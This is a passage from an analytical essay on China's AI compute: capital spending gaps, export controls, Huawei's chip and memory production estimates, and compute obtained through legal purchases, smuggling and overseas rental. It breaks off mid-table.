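The state's position is less clear than Chan's testimony suggests. During DeepSeek's funding talks, The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly prioritizes AGI research over quick profits despite billions in funding* reported that the state-owned National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund was likely to invest about 10 billion yuan, or roughly $1.5 billion. That would be a substantial government investment in a company that openly puts AGI before profit. It seems to conflict with Liang's remark in the transcript that the government wouldn't give him "a single cent", unless he meant subsidies. But the investment would not by itself show that the government has made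 AGI a national goal.

A country that is good at using AI might feel the economic effects of transformative AI sooner than the country that invented it. That would matter a great deal to China, but it would not make a Chinese lab the first to build transformative AI.

### Chips, money or intention

If China comes second, the reason matters. Lifting export controls could change the result if they are holding China back, but would do less if the problem is money. And if the Chinese government doesn't want transformative AI very much, it could change its mind.

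Capital spending, which is what companies spend on data centers, chips and other lasting equipment, is the best available measure of the difference in effort. In May 2026 CNAS estimated that five American companies planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for the year, and later estimates are higher. Two of the comparisons below come from Wallstreetcn's *AI大战* and Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*.

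| What it compares | China | US | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet companies, 2025 (UBS) | $57 billion | roughly ten times as much | about 10% |
| Four Chinese and five American companies, 2026 (Goldman Sachs, via Wallstreetcn) | $100 billion | over $750 billion | about 13% |
| AI infrastructure, including telecom companies, 2026 (Rhodium Group) | $139 billion | about $800 billion | about 17% |

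The rows differ partly because they count different companies, but Goldman Sachs's $100 billion still looks low. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan, about $31 billion, in the first half of 2026, and ByteDance was discussing as much as $70 billion for the year, up from about $25 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (the headline is in Singapore dollars). If the first three kept up that pace and ByteDance spent the full $70 billion, the four would spend about $130 billion in 2026.

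Goldman Sachs warns against reading these figures as a gap in computing power, because data centers are much cheaper to build in China and the state pays for some of them. The Chinese government plans to invest 2 trillion yuan in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. The American figures also include buildings in other countries. Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs pegs global AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026* describes another analysis in which the bank puts AI investment inside the US at only $581 billion. Where the buildings are matters little for the contest between labs, since an American company can use its data centers abroad too.

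Chips have the opposite effect. Goldman Sachs estimates that a unit of compute takes two to four times as much capital spending with Chinese chips as with imported ones. If half of Chinese spending goes on domestic chips, the average yuan buys 63–75% as much compute as it would with imported chips alone. Rhodium Group's figures put US spending at nearly six times China's, so the US would be adding about eight or nine times as much compute. This is a rough figure because it leaves out China's cheaper buildings and the extra that its companies pay for smuggled or rented chips.

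The controls explain most of the higher price of compute, since Chinese foundries cannot buy the best machines, and some of the lower spending, since companies can't spend money on chips that nobody will sell them. Rhodium Group found that Tencent's capital spending fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting chips, while Alibaba, which designs its own chips and has more data centers abroad, did better. Then in 2026 SMIC produced more, H200s became easier to get, and growth in Chinese AI spending jumped from 33% to an expected 103%. Spending would not have responded like that if companies had been short only of money.

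But Chinese AI companies are also short of money. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left over in 2025 after paying for their investments. In the first half of 2026 they fell 16 billion yuan short. Their American counterparts' surplus also shrank, from $191 billion to $14 billion, but those companies borrowed $163 billion in six months, mostly by selling long-term bonds, which Chinese companies have not yet done for AI. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports private AI investment of $12.4 billion in China in 2025, against $285.9 billion in the US. China's AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium Group report, expects finance to be "probably more decisive" than chips in the long run.

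If Chinese companies would spend twice as much without the controls as they do now, or about $280 billion, they would still spend only about a third as much as American companies. The controls would then account for a factor of about three in the compute gap, because without them Chinese companies would spend twice as much and each yuan would buy a third to 60% more compute. A lack of money or ambition would account for another factor of about three. Doubling is a generous guess, and it would be hard to finance. If companies could raise only half as much extra, the controls would explain less of the gap than a lack of money does.

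The two causes also reinforce each other. Labs with fewer chips have worse models to sell and can serve fewer customers, so they earn less and have less to spend on chips. Open release makes this worse, because DeepSeek earns nothing when other companies run its models on their own machines. A lack of money can also take up researchers' time. In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek can't afford as much expert-labeled training data as American labs buy, and that half of its core researchers are labeling data. Later in the meeting, he says that the real limit on labeling is time and has little to do with money, so it isn't clear how much extra funding would help.

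Intention is the hardest of the three to measure, partly because a shortage can look like a preference. Chan attributes China's focus on efficiency and adoption to policy and to a lack of chips and capital. A company that can't afford the largest models has good reason to say it always wanted small, useful ones. ByteDance's plans suggest at least one big company wanted more than it could previously get.

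The government's choices are better evidence. Rhodium Group expects state money to keep going mainly to chips rather than frontier labs. Beijing has required companies to get approval before buying H200s, even when Washington allowed the sales. It has also left many companies training rival models with scattered resources, which Liang calls wasteful. A government that wanted above all to reach AGI in the next two or three years would probably have done the opposite in all three cases. These choices make more sense for a government that cares most about not depending on American technology, or one that expects a long contest.

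If so, the lack of a national push accounts for some of the lag. But a change of policy in Beijing would have limited effects in the short run. Within months, the government could merge labs, pay for their training runs and approve imports of every foreign chip on offer. It would still have to wait for SMIC and the memory makers to produce the rest of the chips it needed.

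## How many AI chips China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so their total computing power will be less than 4% of that of Nvidia's chips. Chinese factories have problems at almost every stage of production.

### Processors without EUV

SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. The TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Because SMIC has only DUV machines, it needs more exposures for each further shrink, which lowers its yield. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm this decade, while TSMC's chips stay about twice as dense.

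A designer can partly make up for this with bigger dies. (A die is a single piece of silicon, and one AI chip can contain several.) But bigger dies fail more often. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies with no defects is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. If 70% of these work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density.

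Huawei probably chose smaller dies for its 2026 chip because they are less likely to have defects. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the new Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would give more than three times as many good dies. But the Ascend 950 is slower, at about 0.5 H100e compared with about 0.8 for the 910C.

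In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire takes this step backward as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most or all of the earlier dies. Huawei got more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, estimated that these dies were equivalent to about a million H100s.

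Patel and colleagues expected these dies to run out by mid-2026, but thought SMIC could replace them. They estimated SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and better at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculated that 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. More recently, though, Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* described SMIC's capacity as limited and its expansion as slow, and the bank Nomura listed advanced wafers and memory as the two limits on China's AI buildout. SMIC could easily become the main bottleneck again once Huawei has more memory.

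### Why memory became the tightest limit

High-bandwidth memory is hard to make because so many parts of each stack have to work. The manufacturer thins several memory dies, stacks them on a base die, and connects the layers with thousands of tiny vertical wires. If each of eight layers is added successfully 96% of the time, 72% of the stacks work, but at 85% per layer, only 27% do.

Until 2026 Huawei could mostly avoid the problem by using foreign memory. The US announced its controls on this memory on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. In that month Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China, according to Patel and colleagues, who put the total from all suppliers at 13 million. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the total was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile in 2026.

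Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, would produce only about 2 million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 AI chips. They thought Huawei could make over 5 million chips if it had unlimited memory.

Their forecast for Chinese memory looks about right, since Epoch AI now estimates that there will be enough of it for around 240,000 chips. They also thought that Huawei could not make even a million chips without more foreign memory, and that slower types of memory were unsuitable for leading models. But Huawei used slower memory in about half of its 2026 chips.

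Those chips, the Ascend 950PR, probably contain memory similar to LPDDR, the kind used in phones. Huawei designed them for the first stage of inference, in which a model processes the user's text. This stage takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Generating the answer takes much more memory traffic, so Huawei makes another version for that stage, the 950DT, with high-bandwidth memory.

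### The 2026 estimate

Epoch AI based its estimate on how many chips each source of memory could supply. The H100e column below is calculated from Epoch's chip counts and the speeds of the two chips.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
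| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have the computing power of 23 million H100s, or about 3.9 H100s each, while Huawei's chips average about 0.6. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, each with less than a sixth of the speed on average, so its total computing power is 3.8% of Nvidia's. That share rises only to 6% at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei.

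The figures for smuggled memory are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls the result highly speculative. But smuggled memory is a small enough share of the total that a large error would not change the estimate much.

Epoch AI assumes elsewhere in its model that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute made by Chinese companies. On that assumption, China as a whole makes about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, or 5% of Nvidia's output. The gap between the two countries' companies is wider than this, because other American companies also design AI chips.

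### What China could make with its own memory

Foreign memory will get scarcer, so Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. It split Huawei's gap with Nvidia into two factors: how much usable memory each company has, and how much compute each gets from a gigabyte of it.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
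| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute (the product) | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The 2026 gap is about 200-fold in this calculation but about 26-fold in the full estimate, because it counts only one row of the earlier table, the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. It leaves out the stockpile, the smuggled memory and all the chips with slower memory.

The 200-fold gap understates what China could make alone, because the slower memory in the 950PR is probably Chinese too. Counting both kinds of Chinese memory gives about 500,000 H100e, which puts Nvidia 46-fold ahead. This slightly overstates Huawei's position, because H100e doesn't account for memory speed and these chips are poor at the second stage of inference.

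For 2028, the same method gives Huawei about 1 million H100e and Nvidia nearly 100 million. China will have much more memory by then, but Nvidia's chips will do far more arithmetic with each gigabyte. Huawei's next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, will do twice as much arithmetic as the 950DT but carry 288 gigabytes of memory, two to three times as much, according to DonanımHaber's *Huawei’nin hedefinde Nvidia’nın çip imparatorluğu var*. As long as memory is the limit, switching to the 960DT will therefore give Huawei no more arithmetic in total.

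Huawei does somewhat better when output is measured by memory bandwidth. On this measure, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output using Chinese HBM at 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth matters a lot for running models, so Huawei is likely to be more competitive at that than a comparison of computing power suggests, though still very far behind.

Huawei has also improved its plans since Epoch AI made these projections. In September 2026 it brought its 960DT chip forward by nine months, to early 2027. Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's, and McGuire had independently estimated 17 times. If the 960DT arrives on time, Nvidia's best chip will be about nine times as fast. A second version, the 960PR, is due in the third quarter of 2027 and will do three times as much 4-bit arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as the 960DT. Its memory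 is only a quarter as fast as the 960DT's, which suggests that Huawei will keep using slower memory to get around the shortage. If Huawei makes many of these chips, its output in 2028 could be well above 1% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI made a much rougher calculation for 2030, using deliberately favorable assumptions. It assumed that Chinese companies would process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100e a year. That is only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, and Nvidia will presumably be making more by 2030.

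The calculation also depended on a guess about the Ascend 980, a chip whose specifications Huawei had not yet published. Huawei has since announced a 4-bit speed 75% higher than the guess, but an 8-bit speed about 10% lower than the guess implied. H100e is based on 8-bit speed, so the 2030 estimate barely changes.

### How the forecasts have held up

People have repeatedly underestimated how many chips Huawei would make. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated that China would make 200,000 that year. McGuire assumed 400,000 in a middle scenario and 800,000 in a high one. He described the high figure as twice the highest public estimates of Huawei's production. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis now estimate the real number at about 800,000. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, halfway between McGuire's scenarios of 1 million and 2 million.

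These errors made little difference to the comparison with Nvidia. McGuire's high scenario put Huawei's 2026 output at about 4% of Nvidia's, the same as Epoch AI's estimate. The middle scenario had half as many chips, which implies about 2%. McGuire calculated that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. McGuire and SemiAnalysis both argue for strict export controls, and these forecasts mostly erred by underestimating Huawei's production, but correcting the errors still leaves Huawei far behind Nvidia.

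After the November rule on rented compute, the investment bank Morgan Stanley slightly cut its forecast for all Chinese designers, to 4.6 million AI chips in 2027 and 6.6 million in 2028, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Memory Blockade Springs A Leak* (2026). If the average chip in 2028 is equivalent to between half an H100e and one, the 2028 forecast comes to 3.3–6.6 million H100e. This is several times Epoch AI's 2028 figure, mainly because Morgan Stanley's forecast covers every company and every kind of memory. It is still less than 7% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia alone.

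IFP estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's total supply and smuggled finished chips another fifth, which leaves a little over half for domestic production and legal imports combined.

UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the AI processors sold in China in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. The shortage could continue even then, because if foreign chips disappear, Chinese companies will have almost all the sales however far they fall short of demand. Demand is now well ahead of supply. Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers have raised prices by 20–50%, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Pak that supply could start to catch up in 2027, because Chinese companies have had four years to develop replacements for the tools they can't buy.

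### Whether CXMT can fix its yields

The projections for 2028 and 2030 depend heavily on CXMT, and late-2026 reports about its progress disagree. In October, Reuters' sources said that 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E, a fairly recent generation, was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT's version performed more like the previous generation in tests. Morgan Stanley then reported that CXMT had entered mass production in November with yields of about 40%. That month, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* concluded that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume.

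These reports conflict less than they seem to, because a company can start mass production while most of its output is scrap, and yields normally rise in the first months. Nobody outside CXMT can probably estimate its yield more precisely than 20–40%.

Better yields would help, but not enough by themselves. Raising CXMT's yield from 20%, the lowest reported figure, to SK Hynix's 70% would multiply its output by 3.5. Even if Epoch AI assumed a 20% yield when it estimated a 73-fold memory gap for 2026, an immediate jump to 70% would only shrink that gap to about 21-fold. Most of the expected improvement has to come from new capacity. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month two years later.

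CXMT has plenty of money to make HBM. Its net profit in the first nine months of 2026 was 132 billion yuan, or nearly $20 billion. But that profit came from ordinary memory, which its main factory makes with yields above 80% and which earned a gross margin of about 85% in the first half of the year. Moving wafers to HBM would mean giving up sales at that margin. High prices for scarce HBM or pressure from Beijing could make the switch worthwhile, but it is not an obvious choice for a newly listed company.

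Packaging could also cause delays. A plant in Shanghai for stacking and packaging HBM was due to open in mid-2026, but its opening has slipped toward the end of the year.

### Bigger clusters

Packaging is otherwise one of China's stronger areas, and Huawei relies on it heavily. Huawei plans to quadruple the speed of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970 of 2028, but SMIC's next process will add only about 20% to transistor density. Nearly all the rest of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. One bad part can ruin the whole package, and a bigger package wastes more good silicon when it fails.

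Huawei also compensates for slow chips by connecting thousands of them. Its new SuperPoD links 8,192 Ascend 950s, which together provide about 4,100 H100e. In one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, all the chips can exchange data with each other at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do that with thousands of chips, so it arranges them in levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. Data going to a distant chip passes through shared links that can get congested.

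How much the narrow links between chips hurt performance depends on the model. Many modern models have a large number of parts called experts, only a few of which process any given piece of text. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips gives the model more memory, and the messages between chips are mostly tiny, so the narrow links matter less. Huawei has a good argument that its system suits such models, but Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the network measurements needed to judge the system's performance.

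The bigger difficulty is that large clusters use up scarce chips. According to McGuire, Huawei could build about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027 even in the high scenario, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 of its racks. Huawei has put many of its latest chips in one of China's largest data centers, in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia. That data center has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American one, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited by Hindustan Times.

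Huawei's clusters may also depend on foreign factories for their network switches. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC makes these switches, which are ordered through shell companies. If SMIC had to make them instead, it would have fewer wafers left for AI chips.

### Stacked processors and a Chinese EUV machine

Huawei's main long-term plan is to stack circuits vertically. Its LogicFolding technique splits a processor across two dies and bonds them face to face. This fits twice as many transistors in the same footprint and lets many signals travel a short vertical distance instead of a long route across the chip. Huawei aims to use 5 nm-class transistors to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

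Huawei already uses the technique in a phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, which it launched in September 2026. Huawei reports that the chip has about 54% more transistors per square millimeter than its predecessor. Analysts at Bernstein think it cut Huawei's gap with Apple from about four years to three, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* describes a teardown in which the lower die held mostly cache and input-output circuits, so Huawei has not yet stacked much logic on logic.

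Stacking dies is much harder for an AI chip than for a phone chip. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks made from phone-sized dies would work, but only about 1% of those made from 800 mm² dies. Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing the dies and bonding only good ones, but if 12 dies in 100 work, they still make only six stacks. An AI chip also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030, about two years after Nvidia is expected to stack dies made with a far denser process.

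A Chinese EUV machine would solve the density problem more directly. A team that includes former ASML engineers finished the Shenzhen prototype in early 2025. It could produce EUV light but had made no working chips when Reuters revealed it that December, according to Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The government wants working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The mirrors are one of the hardest parts, and Chinese institutes are still well behind Zeiss, ASML's German supplier, in making them.

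In autumn 2026 the startup Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source, which it hopes to commercialize in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with the sources of about 10 watts in ASML's 2007 demonstration machines, and says Langdao probably measured its output in a more flattering way. Nomura assumes that no EUV machine will reach mainland China through 2030. Even a machine that made its first chips in 2030 would need more time to produce them in volume.

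China is closer to replacing DUV machines. Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reports that a state-owned company in Shanghai has begun making them and plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Korean industry estimates suggest that Chinese factories will need about 220 more machines in 2027–28. For now they can use foreign machines, including a reserve of 50–100 that are idle or underused. If Congress passes a pending bill to block further sales, these estimates suggest that the reserve will run out around 2029. Lithography is therefore unlikely to stop China's memory makers from expanding before then, but it could do so around the time the output in Epoch AI's 2030 scenario is due.

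### Whether Chinese chips can train a frontier model

A lab needs only part of China's chip output to train one model. About four weeks would have been enough to train Grok 4 on 100,000 H100s running at full speed. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, almost nine times as many. Heim argued in 2025 that export controls can't easily stop a single training run. But labs would have to be able to train on Chinese chips, and most have so far avoided doing so.

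DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also blame Huawei's chips for delaying DeepSeek's next generation of models. Training demands more of chips than inference because thousands of them have to keep exchanging results for weeks, so slow links, faults and immature software do more damage.

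In June 2026 a team led by Huawei had more success with a smaller job, using about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to James (2026), *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training adjusts a model that already exists. The team changed all the model's parameters, which is a demanding form of post-training but still takes far less compute than the original training. The account came from the government of Shenzhen, Huawei's home city.

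DeepSeek's V5 will be a much better test, but reports disagree about how far along its training is. Hindustan Times' sources say DeepSeek "has been training" it on Ascend chips, while *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes a plan for 2027. DeepSeek may have started with smaller trial runs and left the main one for 2027. It has limited use of its chatbot since mid-November to free up computing power for training, so it is clearly training something large.

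Success would also help Huawei improve its software. Nvidia's programming tools are good partly because leading labs have spent years pushing its chips hard and reporting problems. Chinese labs now have strong reasons to do the same for Huawei. Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) reports that in September DeepSeek described how it and Huawei had improved both processing and communication between chips on a system of 128 Ascend 950s. The potential gains from better software are large. Epoch AI cites a test in which changing only the inference software on an Nvidia system made it almost five times as fast.

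Better software is Huawei's most promising option in the next two years because it needs no new factories and improves every chip already installed. But a fivefold improvement would not make up for a 26-fold gap in output, even if Nvidia's software did not improve. Chinese developers still tell Triolo that they prefer Nvidia's chips, so they help Huawei less than they would if they had no choice, though the November rule will leave many of them with less choice. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that analysts expect Ascend systems to fill part of the gap by 2027, but expect Chinese models to fall further behind in the near term.

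## How much computing power China gets from abroad

By 2025, developers had disclosed the training hardware for 22 notable AI models built entirely in China. They trained only two on Chinese chips and the other 20 on foreign ones, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Chinese companies get access to foreign chips by buying those Washington allows, buying smuggled ones, and renting them in data centers outside China.

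ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, estimated each of these and added domestic production.

| Source of compute | H100e | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | 190,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 900,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
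| Rented chips abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

About two-thirds of the total came from abroad. The real share was higher, because TSMC made the processors in many of the Huawei chips that the table counts as Chinese. The world had about 20 million H100e of computing power at the time, and Chinese companies could use roughly 14% of it.

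A companion article at ChinaTalk also arrived at 2.8 million, by estimating how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The two authors didn't compare numbers until they had finished. But the second author acknowledged that the work involved a lot of guesswork and that both estimates might be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

A reader of the first article pointed to a better check, a Chinese government speech giving the country's AI compute as 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, of which an H100 does about one petaFLOP per second, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. That is close to ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million for chips inside China, excluding rented ones. If the figure counts 8-bit operations, it equals only half as many H100s, and ChinaTalk's total would look much too high.

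### Legal purchases

Until October 2022, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A100, the best AI chip of its day. They bought roughly 198,000, each with about a third of the computing power of an H100, for a total of 62,000 H100e. When BIS banned the A100, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China. These did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links between chips to satisfy the rules. BIS banned them too a year later. By then Chinese companies had about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. The H800s alone make up a quarter of all the compute China has bought legally.

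Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the company's best chips. Chinese companies spent nearly $18 billion on 1.5 million H20s before the April 2025 ban, but these count as just 224,000 H100e. The H100e measure is most misleading for the H20, which has unusually fast memory for its arithmetic speed and, according to ChinaTalk, is arguably better than an H100 at running models. Counting each H20 as one H100 for inference would raise China's total from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million H100e. H20s are much more useful for serving customers than for training new models.

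Washington lifted the H20 ban in July 2025, but then Beijing restricted imports of the chip. BIS began to consider licenses for the far more powerful H200 in January 2026, with a reported cap of 75,000 chips per customer, but buyers also needed Beijing's permission. Hindustan Times puts US approvals at nearly 900,000 AI chips, but approved chips aren't necessarily delivered. In November, Nvidia said that it was "no longer shipping" chips including the H200, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

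Rhodium Group found that H200s became easier to get during 2026, so some arrived. ChinaTalk left them out of its figure for China's legal purchases because the orders were still unresolved. Each H200 counts as one H100e. If all the approvals were for H200s and every chip arrived, China's legal purchases would be about three times ChinaTalk's figure.

### Smuggling

Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so smugglers take most of their risk earlier, when they get the chips out of the legitimate supply chain. They set up shell companies or real cloud companies in other countries, order servers through them, and send some or all of the servers on to China. Chinese sellers told reporters about simple tricks such as labeling shipments as tea or toys.

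US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them to brokers for China. According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Together with ten smaller cases, these allegations add up to about 280,000 H100e, nearly 90% of it from Supermicro and Megaspeed.

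Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to estimate all smuggling through 2025 from such cases. The diversion method starts with the alleged amounts, reduces them because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, and then scales them up to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's median guess is that journalists and prosecutors have found 25% of the total, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expected a higher detection rate than for some other kinds of smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier shipments.

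The diversion method gives a median of 530,000 H100e. At a 25% detection rate, that implies that about 130,000 of the alleged 280,000 H100e reached China. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible. With the same 130,000, the total would be 1.3 million at 10% and about 165,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's range for this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the guess about the detection rate accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty.

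The resale method multiplies the number of sellers in the market inside China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers with about 200 to 12,000 chips each. The middle values, 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI then added about a fifth for chips that buyers brought in without going through the market. For 2024 and 2025 together, the method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

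Epoch AI combined the two into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined range is narrower because averaging lets errors in one method offset errors in the other. This is a little optimistic, because both methods rely heavily on the same kind of press investigation and share five cases, so they could easily err in the same direction.

The closeness of Epoch AI's estimate to ChinaTalk's 450,000 is also only weak evidence that they are right, because both built on work that Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist did for CNAS. Their estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI got a higher total than ChinaTalk mainly because it assumed that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, Nvidia's newer generation, which are about two and a half times as fast as an H100. The estimates also change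 a lot with the news. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public.

Trade records are more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100e. That one route through one country would account for more than half of the low end of Epoch AI's range, so the true total is probably well above the low end.

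Smuggled chips are less useful than legal ones because Nvidia won't repair them. But Chinese companies have built several large clusters from them, including some with Blackwells, according to Hindustan Times. Gwern's 2024 view that smuggling could supply chips but not big working clusters therefore no longer holds, although industry insiders say these clusters are still far too little for the training Chinese labs want to do.

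### Renting

In October 2023, BIS barred companies from exporting advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. BIS didn't specify whether this covered chips rented out to Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Companies generally assumed that it didn't. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the world's biggest importers of AI chips, and much of the capacity went to Chinese customers.

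These are often large, long-term deals. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes contracts of five to seven years, and a $1.2 billion agreement that gave Tencent the use of 15,000 Blackwell B200s from a Japanese cloud provider, equivalent to nearly 40,000 H100e. Some Chinese companies probably also rent inside the US, but the Carnegie Endowment thinks that most prefer other countries because the US government can more easily collect intelligence within its own borders.

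Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power China rents abroad. None of the four big American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute served Chinese firms. ChinaTalk estimated the total by adding up known and suspected projects, giving each a range of sizes, and including a multiplier for undiscovered deals. The most important unknown was the size of a cluster that Oracle built for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

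In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The low figure comes from press reports and company disclosures. For the high figure, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold since 2022 and subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left 16 million. Subtracting the chips set aside for American frontier labs and some of the smaller owners' chips left about 9 million. This includes all the chips anyone could have rented, so it is an upper limit on China's share, not a realistic estimate. King thought the real figure was probably close to 670,000.

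Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese labs could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and a distant data center. This is almost certainly wrong, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results with one another inside the data center but need to exchange little with China. One reader made this objection and suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

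Chinese labs have used chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China by renting them or obtaining smuggled ones. According to Business Standard, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

### Making the counts agree

Published shares for smuggling and renting differ mostly because some counts include rented chips and others leave them out.

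| Count | Includes rented chips? | Result |
|---|---|---|
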